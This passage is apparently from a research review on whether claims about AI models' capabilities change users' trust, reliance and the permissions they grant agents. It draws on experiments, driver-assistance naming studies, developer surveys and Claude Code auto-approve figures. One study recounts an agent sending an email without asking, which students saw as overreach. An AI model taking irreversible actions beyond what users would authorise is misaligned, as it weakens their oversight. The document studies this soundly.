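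The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76 on a seven-point scale, against 2.40 for everyone else. It increased belief in both cognitive and emotional capacities, including ones the video never mentioned. But it did not increase trust, and people who watched it trusted the models' outputs less than people who watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77). Evidently, people can credit a model with more of a mind without being more likely to expect it to be right.

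Nine months later the group ran a follow-up with 604 new participants to see whether the videos also changed reliance. Each person answered eight obscure questions with two possible answers, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. A fictitious system called Theta offered an answer with an explanation. Half of its answers were wrong, and half of its explanations contradicted themselves. The researchers counted how often people submitted the same answer as Theta.

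| Video watched | Agreed with Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

These differences are no larger than chance would produce. The companion video again raised belief in the models' mental capacities, but reliance stayed about the same. Contradictions in the explanations had a much larger effect, cutting agreement from 85% to 62%.

The one exception to the null result was that people who had watched the machine video were more put off by contradictions than the others, agreeing with only 57% of the inconsistent answers. They were no more sceptical than the others when the explanation was consistent. Chen and colleagues suggest that describing models as machines might keep people vigilant. If the effect holds up, it would be the most useful in this literature, because people relied less only on the answers that gave them a reason to.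 But the evidence comes from one experiment, which used many more faulty answers than a current model would give and questions where participants had nothing to lose.

The largest of these studies, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), found the smallest effect. Its 954 participants read short pitches for pairs of invented products and chose the one they would trust more. In each pair, one pitch used humanlike language, describing systems that "know", "decide" or "tell" the user things, and the other avoided it. When people chose for themselves as users, they picked the humanlike version 51% of the time. Humanlike wording seemed to increase trust in some products, such as personal assistants, and reduce it in others, but these patterns mostly weakened when the type of humanlike wording changed.

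Participants' comments are more informative about delegation than the averages. Many distrusted both products and looked for the one that could do less damage. One trusted AI more to transport goods than to transport people, and another preferred a system that recommended hobbies to one that handled money. They were judging the stakes of the job, which did not depend on how the product was described.

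### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from treating all descriptions as one thing. The table leaves out ratings and compares only what people did.

| Study | What the description varied | What people did | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morabito and colleagues | The model's rank and scores | Worked with a chatbot | Shorter prompts and more copying on one task; none on quality |
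| Khadpe and colleagues | The kind of person the bot resembled | Planned a trip by chat | None on wording; longer chats with "warm" bots |
| Kosch and colleagues | Whether an AI was helping | Solved puzzles | None on errors |
| Chen and colleagues | Machine, tool or companion | Answered questions with an AI's help | None overall; less reliance on contradictory answers after the machine video |
| Inie and colleagues | Humanlike or plain wording | Chose between pitches | Not measured; nobody used a system |

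The null results from studies of humanlike wording and companionship are weak evidence against the idea that claims about competence change reliance, because neither is a claim about capability. A model can sound warm and chatty but perform poorly, and readers seem to know this. The sham AI experiments did promise participants a benefit, but participants could not overrule the system.

The experiments also gave people very different amounts of other evidence. People who only read a pitch had nothing else to go on except the nature of the job, which many of them used. People who could see Theta's answer could look for contradictions in it, and finding one would affect their judgment much more than a video they had watched ten minutes earlier.

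This may also explain why the competence descriptions backfired in 2020 but not in 2026. Psychologists distinguish between assimilation, where people see what they expected to see, and contrast, where they judge an experience by how far it departs from expectation. When a "toddler" compares hotel packages in fluent English, users can easily see that it exceeds its description, so contrast dominates. It is much harder to judge whether an acronym is funny, and ratings in the 2026 study moved in the direction that contrast predicts, but not far enough to reverse the order. This explanation is an inference from two studies that differ in many other ways. If it is right, claims about an AI's competence will influence users longest where they can't easily judge the work. That would be a particular problem with expert-level claims, because people tend to want an expert for the work they are least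 able to check.

### Product names on the road

Research on driver assistance comes closer to measuring authority, because a camera can record when drivers hand over control by taking their hands off the wheel. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, put 90 people in the same Cadillac on the same motorway in Maryland. The car's Super Cruise system steers, accelerates and brakes, but it can't deal with many common hazards, so the driver has to keep watching the road.

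The researchers covered up the branding and gave the system one of two names. Some participants learned to use "DriveAssist", from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Others learned to use "AutonoDrive", from materials that stressed what it could do and how much work it would save. Both sets of materials contained the same safety information and nothing false. Participants then drove about 31 miles with the system on.

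| During the drive | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Hands away from the wheel, soon after first switching on | 81% of the time | 61% |
| Hands away from the wheel, whole drive | 88% | 77% |
| Feet away from the pedals, whole drive | 70% | 54% |
| Took more than 5 seconds to retake the wheel | 23% of drivers | 6% |

The differences in hand and foot position were statistically significant. The last row covers a moment when the car handed back control without warning, and it shows no reliable difference between the names. Few drivers were slow to respond, and a researcher in the passenger seat often told those drivers to take the wheel, which cut the longest delays short.

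After the training, 88 of the 90 participants correctly answered that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. The two groups therefore knew the same rule but behaved differently. Studies of agents that rely on asking users whether they understand that they should supervise could miss such a difference.

Driving the car did not correct the AutonoDrive group's overconfidence. Before the drive, they were more confident than the DriveAssist group that the car would avoid a collision in all eight situations the researchers described, most of which it probably couldn't handle. After the drive, a significant difference remained in only three, because the DriveAssist drivers had become *more* confident. The Maryland road was dry, quiet and well marked, and little happened that could have taught drivers the system's limits. Singer and Jenness contrast this with a simulator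 study by Beggiato and Krems (2013), in which people made three trips with adaptive cruise control over six weeks. The group that had read an overstated description lost trust with each trip and ended with the least trust of any group. Similarly, users whose AI agent works well on their first ten jobs may learn little about its limits.

Recognising that a name exaggerates may not help much either. In the AutonoDrive group, 42% said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, against 11% for DriveAssist, and yet the group as a whole still overestimated it. (The sceptics and the overestimators could be different people.)

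It is impossible to say how much of this is due to the name, because the researchers changed so much else along with it. The AutonoDrive video had an energetic narrator who hurried through the limitations in a flat voice. Its driver sat smiling with her hands behind her head, and the live demonstrator threw his hands up from the wheel. Some participants may simply have copied the posture, which wasn't wrong, since Super Cruise permits hands-free driving. The figures show that people gave the car more control, but they don't establish that people gave it too much.

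A survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, tested the effect of a product's name alone, but it measured only opinions. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, asked a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers about two of five product names, chosen at random, without giving the brand or a description. More people considered each risky behaviour safe with "Autopilot" than with any other name. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names, which included Super Cruise and ProPilot Assist. Similarly, 6% thought it would be safe to take a nap with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other names.

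The other four names differed much less from one another, so the result is mostly about a single word. Many respondents had probably also heard of Tesla's Autopilot, in which case their answers reflected the product's reputation as well as its name. Surveys of owners can't separate the two. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, an IIHS survey of about 600 regular users of Cadillac, Nissan and Tesla systems, compared products that differed in design as well as name. The percentages are also dated, because American drivers came to trust assistance features more between 2019 and 2025, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*.

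A driving simulator study in Germany traces the effect of a description furthest, through changes in supervision to simulated crashes. Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) gave people introductory material that either promoted or lowered trust in an automated car. Singer and Jenness report that the group with the trust-promoting material spent more time looking away from the road, intervened less often when the car's behaviour was questionable, and responded more slowly when it handed back control in a dangerous situation. They were also more likely to crash.

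### From cars to software agents

The effect may be weaker with software agents. Drivers in these experiments could not narrow what the car was allowed to do, and in the Maryland study a researcher had told them to use the system as much as they could. Agent users can choose settings between read-only and full access, so someone who is impressed but careful can give an agent more authority without giving it full access.

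Other differences, however, suggest that the same degree of overconfidence could do more harm with a coding agent than in a car, though nobody has measured whether the degree is the same. Drivers have a strong motive to avoid a crash because they could be hurt in it. They can see the road the whole time, and Super Cruise tracks their eyes and sounds an alarm if they look away. Coding agents don't generally check whether the user is reading. A driver can also take back control by gripping the wheel, whereas a "don't ask again" rule can stay in force after the user's initial enthusiasm has faded.

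### The missing experiment

A search of 2026 preprints found no experiment that varies a capability claim and then records which permissions people grant an agent. Several studies cover part of this question. Salerno and colleagues studied practitioners' permission decisions but did not vary what anyone had heard about the agent. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) followed 20 students new to delegation as they used OpenClaw, an agent that can send emails, write files and run commands. It examines how trust varies with a task's privacy, stakes and reversibility.

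*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) comes closest to testing this question, but it did not vary how capable the assistant was said to be. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day, as it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. Some approved or refused each action, some let the assistant decide when to ask, and some wrote standing rules in advance. All participants saw the same descriptions of the actions and were told to treat the job "like supervising a new assistant", which itself implies modest competence. Replacing "new" with "highly experienced" for half of the participants would have provided a first test of whether describing the assistant as more capable changes how people use it.

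A fuller version could combine that simulated day with a landing page. Every participant would get the same agent and model. One group would read no capability information, a second would read a benchmark score, a third would read that the agent performs like a senior executive assistant, and a fourth would read its measured error rate on this kind of work. The claims should cover only part of the day's work, such as correspondence but not payments, to test whether participants widen the agent's permissions for both.

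Participants would then set the agent's scope and approval rules on a form with nothing selected in advance, because a default would outweigh the effect of the claim. They should stand to lose something through the agent's actions, such as part of their bonus payment. Some actions would be easy to undo and others impossible, and a few would go beyond what the participant had asked for, to test whether people who trust the agent more allow more of these. The researchers would also need to measure participants' beliefs about the agent, but should do so before the permissions form for only half of the sample, since people who have just rated an agent as highly capable may feel obliged to act consistently with that rating. A second session a week later would show whether the effect lasts.

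A study testing whether capability claims change the permissions users grant would have to be larger than most of the studies so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the 2026 study's effect on perceived usefulness (*d* = 0.43), it would need about 85 people per group. If the effect on permissions is only half that size, which is plausible given the null results on behaviour so far, it would need about 340 per group.

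The result would be easiest to interpret if users' beliefs changed but the permissions they granted didn't, because the chain would then break at its third link, at least for first-time users. If both changed, the size of the effect would matter more than its existence, so the experiment should also include a group that reads no claim but finds auto-approve already switched on. If that setting changed the agent's authority ten times as much as the word "expert" did, the wording of launch pages would be a minor part of the problem.

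## Why would belief in a model's expertise widen its authority?

An expert-level claim widens an agent's authority only if users extend their belief in its expertise to other tasks, keep that belief while working with the agent, and therefore come to see approving each action as a waste of time. Experiments have tested the first two conditions fairly well. The case for the third rests mostly on reasoning about whether approving each action is worth the effort, with some support from surveys and small studies.

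### How belief carries over

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults use one simulated AI assistant for three jobs: spotting grammar errors, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. Each participant did ten rounds of each job, for 7,200 rounds in all. In each round, participants answered themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the AI's chance of getting the next one right. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and randomised the order of the jobs.

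Participants whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one job began the next with an estimate about 3 to 4 points higher. Part of this could come from personality, because people who generally trust automation started every job with higher estimates. The 3-point figure comes from an analysis that accounts for such differences between people. The AI's accuracy on the previous job provides clearer evidence that experience carries over, because it depended only on the random order. That accuracy predicted participants' next starting estimate when the analysis left out their own beliefs.

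Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between jobs as irrational because the jobs were unrelated. That seems too strict, since participants had no way of knowing how the AI's accuracy varied, and a system that does well on one kind of question often does well on others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) is better evidence that people generalize too much. Its participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

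Participants' beliefs also predicted whether they let the AI answer. In an analysis that included belief in the AI and self-confidence, rating the AI as 10 points more accurate went with about 21% higher odds of letting it answer, while being 10 points more confident in one's own ability went with about 14% lower odds. Biswas and colleagues conclude that belief in the AI is the stronger influence. Their other analyses point the same way, but the margins of error in this one are wide enough that the two influences could be equal. They also suggest, but didn't test, that presenting a model as an "expert" could erode users' confidence in themselves. If so, an expert-level claim would encourage delegation both by strengthening belief in the AI and by weakening self-confidence.

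### What a claim is worth after ten jobs

The Beta-Binomial model, a standard way to model this kind of learning, represents a belief as counts of imagined past successes and failures, and each real result adds one to the matching count. Suppose a launch page persuades a user that an agent succeeds 95% of the time, and the user gives this the same weight as having watched it succeed at 19 jobs out of 20. The user then sees it succeed at 7 jobs out of 10. Their estimate of its success rate should now be (19 + 7) / (20 + 10), or about 87%.

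A second user has not read the claim and starts from a flat prior, which counts as one success and one failure. After the same ten jobs, seven of them successful, this user should estimate the model's success rate at (1 + 7) / (2 + 10), or about 67%. The claim still makes a difference of 20 percentage points between the two users' estimates.

In practice, it would probably be worth more. Biswas and colleagues found that participants revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the model prescribes. The table shows how half-sized revisions would change the estimates of both users, and of a third who suspects the 95% figure is advertising and gives it the weight of only two jobs.

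| User | Belief at the start | After 7 successes in 10 | With half-sized revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read nothing | 50% | 67% | 58% |
| Discounts the claim | 95% | 74% | 85% |
| Accepts the claim | 95% | 87% | 91% |

Slow learning widens the gap between the first and last users from 20 points to about 32. It also makes suspicion less helpful than it should be.

The figure of one half is uncertain. The researchers worked out how far each participant should have moved their estimate by asking how a hypothetical right or wrong answer would change it. Many replies were inconsistent, and fewer than half of the rounds passed the strictest check. Noise in these replies would also make people look like slower learners than they were. The figure also can't hold forever, because someone who always moved half as far as they should would never reach the truth.

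Participants in the experiment saw the correct answer every time, but users of agents often don't see it. If the user who accepted the claim missed the three failures, they would count ten successes, and their belief would *rise* to 97%.

### Generalising from one answer

People apply what they believe about a model's ability at one task to only some other tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected nearly 19,000 of these judgments across 79 kinds of task, and call the pattern in them the "human generalization function". For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate at all. Seeing a model correctly answer a question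 about a sitcom, for instance, should barely change what people expect of its arithmetic. Similarly, people who learn that a model is good at contest programming may raise their expectations of its other software work but not of its ability to book flights.

Users who generalise from a model's successes can get worse results from a better model. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who sees the second model's successes may conclude that it can do all of mathematics, and so give it single-variable problems too. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question, but it makes more errors because the user trusts it with more questions.

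Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) compare two self-driving systems in *PredictaBoard*. One always detects pedestrians by day but often fails at night, while the other performs better on average but fails at random. They consider the first safer because its driver knows when to take over.

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight models that are now long out of date, using a program trained on the survey in place of human users. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when the program required only 50% confidence before using a model, and worst when it required 99%. The second result is weak because the eight scores at that level ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and each came from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The similarity of those scores is more informative than their ranking. At the 99% level, they mostly measure how much users doubt that a model can answer the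 questions it gets wrong, and the program gave all eight models roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people assume whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI. People therefore take success on a hard task as strong evidence of general ability, since a person who could do it could surely do easier ones. This applies directly to expert-level claims, which are in effect reports of success on hard tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux tested their explanation with 414 school mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder problems, and their opinion of it rose more after it solved a hard problem than an easy one.

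Their second experiment shows this affecting delegation. Over 60 rounds, participants assigned colour-coded problems to a human or an AI and learned whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on each colour, while the humans were right 78% of the time on the easy colour and 23% on the hard one. The best policy was therefore to give the AI only the hard problems. At the end, participants chose who would do ten more problems of each colour. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% gave it both colours, compared with 15% when it was presented as a plain "black box". The groups had fewer than 60 people each, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but changing only the presentation affected how much work people handed over.

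A later experiment did not find an effect that this theory predicts. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, then asked what they would pay to use it. If people assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI, failures on simple diagrams should lower their bids more than failures on complex ones. The difference in bids was about a cent and not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues suggest that both patterns of failure were equally easy to learn. If so, people may tolerate an AI's odd strengths and weaknesses once they can see what they are.

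Current models still have such weaknesses, and they can be hard to see. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which examines AI in regulated firms, describes an open-weight model that was 93% accurate across all the workflows tested but 32% accurate on reconciliation, where two closed models scored at least 97%. All four models had overall accuracy between 93% and 97%, so a buyer who had seen only those figures would have had little reason to expect such a difference. A short demonstration could also miss the problem, because the open-weight model was better at answering whether a statement reconciled than at giving the amount of the discrepancy.

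### When approval stops being worth it

A simple rule shows how a stronger belief could lead to a wider permission. It is an illustration and not a finding from any study. Suppose an agent asks before each action, and reading and judging the request costs the user *c* in time and attention. The user believes the action is right with probability *p*. A wrong action that goes ahead will lose *L*, and the user has a probability *d* of catching the error in review. Reviewing the action therefore saves (1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* on average. A user who weighs only these costs will drop approval when

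(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* < *c*

If a user earns $60 an hour, a one-minute review costs $1. If they catch every error and believe the agent is 99% reliable, a review costs more than they expect it to save when a mistake would lose less than $100. If they believe it is 99.9% reliable, that limit rises to $1,000. The table gives the limit for other values.

| Believed reliability | Catches every error | Catches half | Catches one in ten |
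|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $20 | $40 | $200 |
| 99% | $100 | $200 | $1,000 |
| 99.9% | $1,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |

Small changes in believed reliability matter most near 100%. Going from 95% to 96% raises the first limit from $20 to $25, while going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies it by ten. The seven-point intelligence ratings in the landing-page experiment are far too coarse to detect that second change. A claim can produce it in a minute, whereas a user starting from a flat prior would need to see about 100 flawless jobs to believe in 99% reliability and about 1,000 to believe in 99.9%.

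Under the same rule, overgeneralising could cost money. Suppose each error loses $10, and the model is the one that was 93% accurate overall but 32% accurate on reconciliation. A user who relies on the overall figure expects a perfect review to save about 70 cents per item, less than the $1 it costs, and stops reviewing. On reconciliation, each review would have saved about $6.80.

Expecting to catch few errors has the same effect as trusting the agent more. Someone who is 99% sure of the agent but expects to catch only one error in ten has a limit of $1,000, the same as someone who is 99.9% sure and expects to catch every error. A low catch rate is realistic, since participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small but consequential errors when they reviewed a log of an agent's steps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that shallow review becomes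 rational, even for someone who means to be careful, when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote.

But "rational" here means only that review costs more than it saves. Suppose the agent is 99% reliable, an error loses $900, and the user catches one error in ten. Reviewing an action costs $1 and saves an average of 90 cents, so the user stops reviewing. The expected loss is then $9 per action, compared with $9.10 for review plus the errors it misses. If the action is worth less than $9 to the user, both choices leave the user worse off on average, and it would be better to restrict what the agent can reach or not to delegate the action. A user who thinks only about whether to keep clicking "allow" may never consider these options, and may also ignore losses that fall on an employer or a customer.

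Under this rule, a rise in the cost of review can widen authority even if belief doesn't change. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of checking it, and that this creates economic pressure to deploy agents unverified. If a job takes an hour to check instead of a minute, the limits in the table rise sixtyfold. The possible loss would probably rise too, but not necessarily by as much.

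The rule treats each action separately, which makes dropping approval look better than it is when errors spread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a model in which unreviewed errors feed into later unreviewed actions. The best share of actions to leave unreviewed is (*c* − *h*) / 2*βh*, as long as that falls between 0 and 1, where *c* is the review cost, *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* measures how fast errors spread. In its examples, an agent whose expected harm is about a third of the review cost should take 78% of its actions unreviewed, but at 80% of the review cost the share falls to 8%. The rule would drop approval completely in both cases. These numbers are also illustrative, but a user who thought the second agent made 60% fewer errors than it did would leave most of its actions unreviewed when nearly all of them needed checking.

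### Do people decide this way?

People consider what they could lose when they delegate to an agent. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 students rated the agent OpenClaw on a five-point scale after each of five tasks. Their wish for it to ask first averaged 4.65 when it emailed a professor and no more than 2.85 on any other task. One of the other tasks was choosing the final version of an assignment to submit. A mistake there could also be serious, but the agent only gave advice, which the student could check before acting. By the end, 18 of the 20 considered the agent riskier than an ordinary chatbot. Fourteen of the 20 considered it more capable, yet as a group the students still wanted to approve its emails.

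The students also rated the email task as less successful than the others, so doubts about quality may explain some of this. One student had explicitly told the agent to send the message but still wanted to see it first, in case there was something to add or leave out. *p* is therefore ambiguous unless it is defined as the probability that an action is what the user *wants*. A model can write as well as a professional without knowing what the user would prefer to leave unsaid. Expert-level claims rarely cover knowledge of the user's preferences, so a user who takes "expert" to mean "will do what I want" is inferring too much from them.

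Software practitioners also seem to think about losses. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permissions that were read-only, 82% if the environment was isolated, and 57% if they trusted the tool or vendor. These percentages show how many people selected each factor, but not how much it mattered to them. However, 56% said they would never give an agent root access, meaning full control of the machine. Under the rule, a high enough *p* would justify any permission, so these respondents either consider the possible loss enormous or aren't weighing it at all.

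### When users see an agent fail

The best-known evidence against a lasting effect of expert-level claims is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described in 2015. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) recounts that people in their experiments avoided an algorithmic forecaster after watching it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human. If users of agents react the same way, one visible mistake could undo the trust that a claim of expertise created.

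Some of this reaction is reasonable. The user who gave a claim the weight of 19 successes in 20 should raise their estimate of the agent's success rate from 95% to 95.2% after one more success, but lower it to 90.5% after one failure. If a $1 review catches every error, that failure reduces the loss they would tolerate without approval from $20 to $10.50. A person who expects near-perfection learns much more from a failure than from a success, so a sharp reaction isn't necessarily a bias.

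Current evidence from generative AI suggests a milder response to errors. In the diagram experiment, Anthis and colleagues paid participants 50 cents for each diagram the tool got right. Average bids to use it were 27 cents among people who had seen it fail 10% of the time, 24 cents at 30%, and 21 cents at 50%. If participants had expected the tool to do as well for them as in the demonstration, it would have been worth up to 45 cents to the first group and 25 cents to the last. Bids therefore fell by only 6 cents while the tool's value fell by 20, and participants undervalued the most reliable tool the most. They had to write their own prompts, so they may have doubted themselves as well as the tool. This looks more like general caution and slow learning than a collapse in trust after an error.

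The kind of mistake an AI makes can also affect whether people keep using it. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. Some saw answers that misunderstood the question as a person might, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy. Others saw equally useless answers that no sensible person would give. Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of the second. People who expect an AI to fail like a human expert may therefore give up on a good system because of one absurd answer, while plausible errors are less likely to put them off.

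Giving users some control can reduce their aversion to algorithms. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) cites later research that found people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Users might therefore delegate more to an agent that lets them edit an email before it goes out than to one whose maker simply calls it an expert.

Aversion and caution also lead some users to give agents too little authority, and an accurate claim can help them. Suppose an agent is 99% reliable on a user's work, and the user has seen it complete ten jobs without an error. A user who started from a flat prior should now believe it is about 92% reliable. If a review costs $1 and catches every error, they should keep reviewing any action that could lose more than $12. A user who instead started from a 95% claim, giving it the weight of 20 jobs, would believe 97% and set the limit at $30.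 The agent's true reliability would justify a limit of $100, so the claim brings the second user closer to the right limit, though both still review more than they need to.

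## How much authority do users grant, and what leads them to grant more?

Users grant agents a lot of authority, and more as they gain experience, even though most say they trust AI only under certain conditions. Their stated views come from surveys, while most evidence of their behaviour comes from Anthropic, which can see what people do in Claude Code and earns money when they use it more. Neither source includes what users had heard about a model's capabilities, so the evidence can show whether people who trust an agent more also want to give it more authority, but not whether a company's claims produced that trust.

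### What developers say about trust

In annual surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the share of developers who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025 (*A look back before we look forward*, 2026). Trust did not keep up with use. In the *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, but only 33% trusted the accuracy of the output and 46% distrusted it.

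Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), with 30,903 responses, reports much higher trust in AI than the 2025 survey, but the two surveys asked different questions. More than 87% of respondents in 2026 had some trust in AI's output, which the report calls "a huge increase from 31% last year". (The 2025 results gave 33%, and Stack Overflow doesn't explain the difference.) In 2025, Stack Overflow asked how much developers trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools", with answer options from high trust to high distrust. In 2026, it asked about the output of "AI tools or AI agents", and most of the answer options described a condition for trusting it.

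| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% is the sum of the four answers that include any trust at all, so comparing it with the 2025 figure isn't sound. Someone who "somewhat distrusted" AI's accuracy in 2025 could have picked the first answer in 2026, since a distrustful person would check the output. Counting only the two "many tasks" answers as trust gives 23%, which makes trust seem to have fallen, but that comparison isn't sound either.

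The share of developers with a favourable view of using AI at work changed less, from 60% in 2025 to 62% in 2026. The "very favorable" share rose more, from 23% to 32%, but the next answer down had changed from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable", which may have led some people to choose the higher answer. If trust had almost tripled in a year, the overall favourable share would probably have risen by more than two points.

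The new question is still more useful for studying delegation, because it covers what developers would trust AI with. Only one in fifteen would trust it with important decisions. Nearly half rely on being able to check the output easily, which they can do when an agent writes a short function but often can't when it changes dozens of files. The question doesn't separate agents from other tools, so it can't show whether developers trust an agent less than a chatbot. In the 2025 survey, which covered agents separately, 87% of respondents were concerned about the accuracy of the information agents provide. That is compatible with 87% having some trust a year later, because a person can trust a tool for small jobs and still worry about its accuracy.

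Developers report similar limits on their use of AI. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents do so daily. Of developers who use AI in their work, 67% have it write code in areas they know well, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live software that customers depend on. In 2025, 76% had no plans to use AI for deployment and monitoring. Some of this caution comes from employers, since 28% said in 2025 that their company's rules barred them from using agents.

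### The wish to be asked first

Three studies from 2026 asked in more detail what people would let an agent do, and all three found that some people wanted to confirm actions that are hard to undo. This was clearest among software practitioners. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of the 107 respondents to the permission questions said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. 69% were less likely to allow deletion than other permissions, and 23% said they would never allow it. One interviewee described an agent asking to delete the entire C drive, and preferred to do any justified deletion by hand.

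The students in *Assistant or Actor?* wanted OpenClaw to ask before emailing a professor, and they trusted it less on that task (3.10 out of 5) than on the other four (3.80 to 3.95). All 20 said the riskiest part of the email task was that OpenClaw didn't ask for confirmation, even though the task was to draft *and send* the message. Most thought the message itself was adequate or good. The paper calls this reaction "delegation regret", dissatisfaction with an agent that did a competent job but took a step the user would have wanted to authorise. Eight students reacted similarly but more mildly when they asked for a schedule and the agent also saved a file.

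The email differed from the other tasks because it couldn't be unsent and it went to another person, whose opinion mattered to the student. The study can't show which of these differences made the students want to be asked, but it does show that people can want to grant the same agent very different amounts of authority for different tasks. The students did all five tasks in one session of about 45 minutes, so what each student had heard about OpenClaw beforehand was the same for every task.

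The largest of the three studies provides the least clear evidence that users want confirmation. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks, from adjusting the heating to helping with emotional distress. Each participant considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. They chose "the entire amount" 15% of the time and "none" 16%. On a scale from 0 to 4, they wanted the most automation for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and the least for mental health and emotional support (1.51).

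Participants who wanted at least some automation also described how the AI should do the job. Wheeler and colleagues emphasise a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One participant wanted an agent to find suitable appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But participants explicitly reserved review, approval or the final decision for a person in only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable answers. This figure probably underestimates the preference, because the question didn't mention approval and people often leave out what they take for granted. Even so, 8.8% is far below the unanimous reaction of 20 students who had just watched an agent send an email in their name.

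Wheeler and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on whether users who trust an agent more want to give it more authority. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation, the strongest relationship they found. Among people who trusted the agent equally, those who had already used AI for the same job wanted 0.16 points more automation. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference once the analysis accounted for trust and the other factors.

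A generally positive attitude to AI made no measurable difference either, but broad enthusiasm, of the kind a launch speech creates, could still lead people to delegate more. If enthusiasm works by raising people's trust in an agent for each particular job, comparing people with equal trust hides its effect. It is also unclear whether trust makes people want to delegate or the reverse. Participants rated imaginary agents and answered both questions in one sitting, and someone who badly wants to be rid of a chore may persuade themselves to trust any agent that would do it.

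### What users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tracked how often people using Claude Code on their own projects ran full auto-approve and how often they interrupted a "turn", the work Claude does between starting and stopping. In August, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default, it published further figures on prompts, plans and settings.

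| What users did in Claude Code | How often | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Ran full auto-approve, under 50 sessions' experience | About 20% of sessions | February |
| Ran full auto-approve, 750 sessions' experience | Over 40% of sessions | February |
| Interrupted the agent, about 10 sessions' experience | 5% of turns | February |
| Interrupted the agent, more experienced users | About 9% of turns | February |
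| Approved a permission prompt | 97% of prompts | August |
| Rejected a plan | 39% of plans | August |
| Began with permission checks off | 25% of interactive sessions | August |
| Had written a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users | August |

Some of the rules in the last row are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic treats the two kinds of rule as essentially equivalent, because an agent that can run any Python program can do almost anything its user can. It's unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules, so between 24% and 48% of active command-line users had, in effect, stopped reviewing commands. The share of users with any such rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

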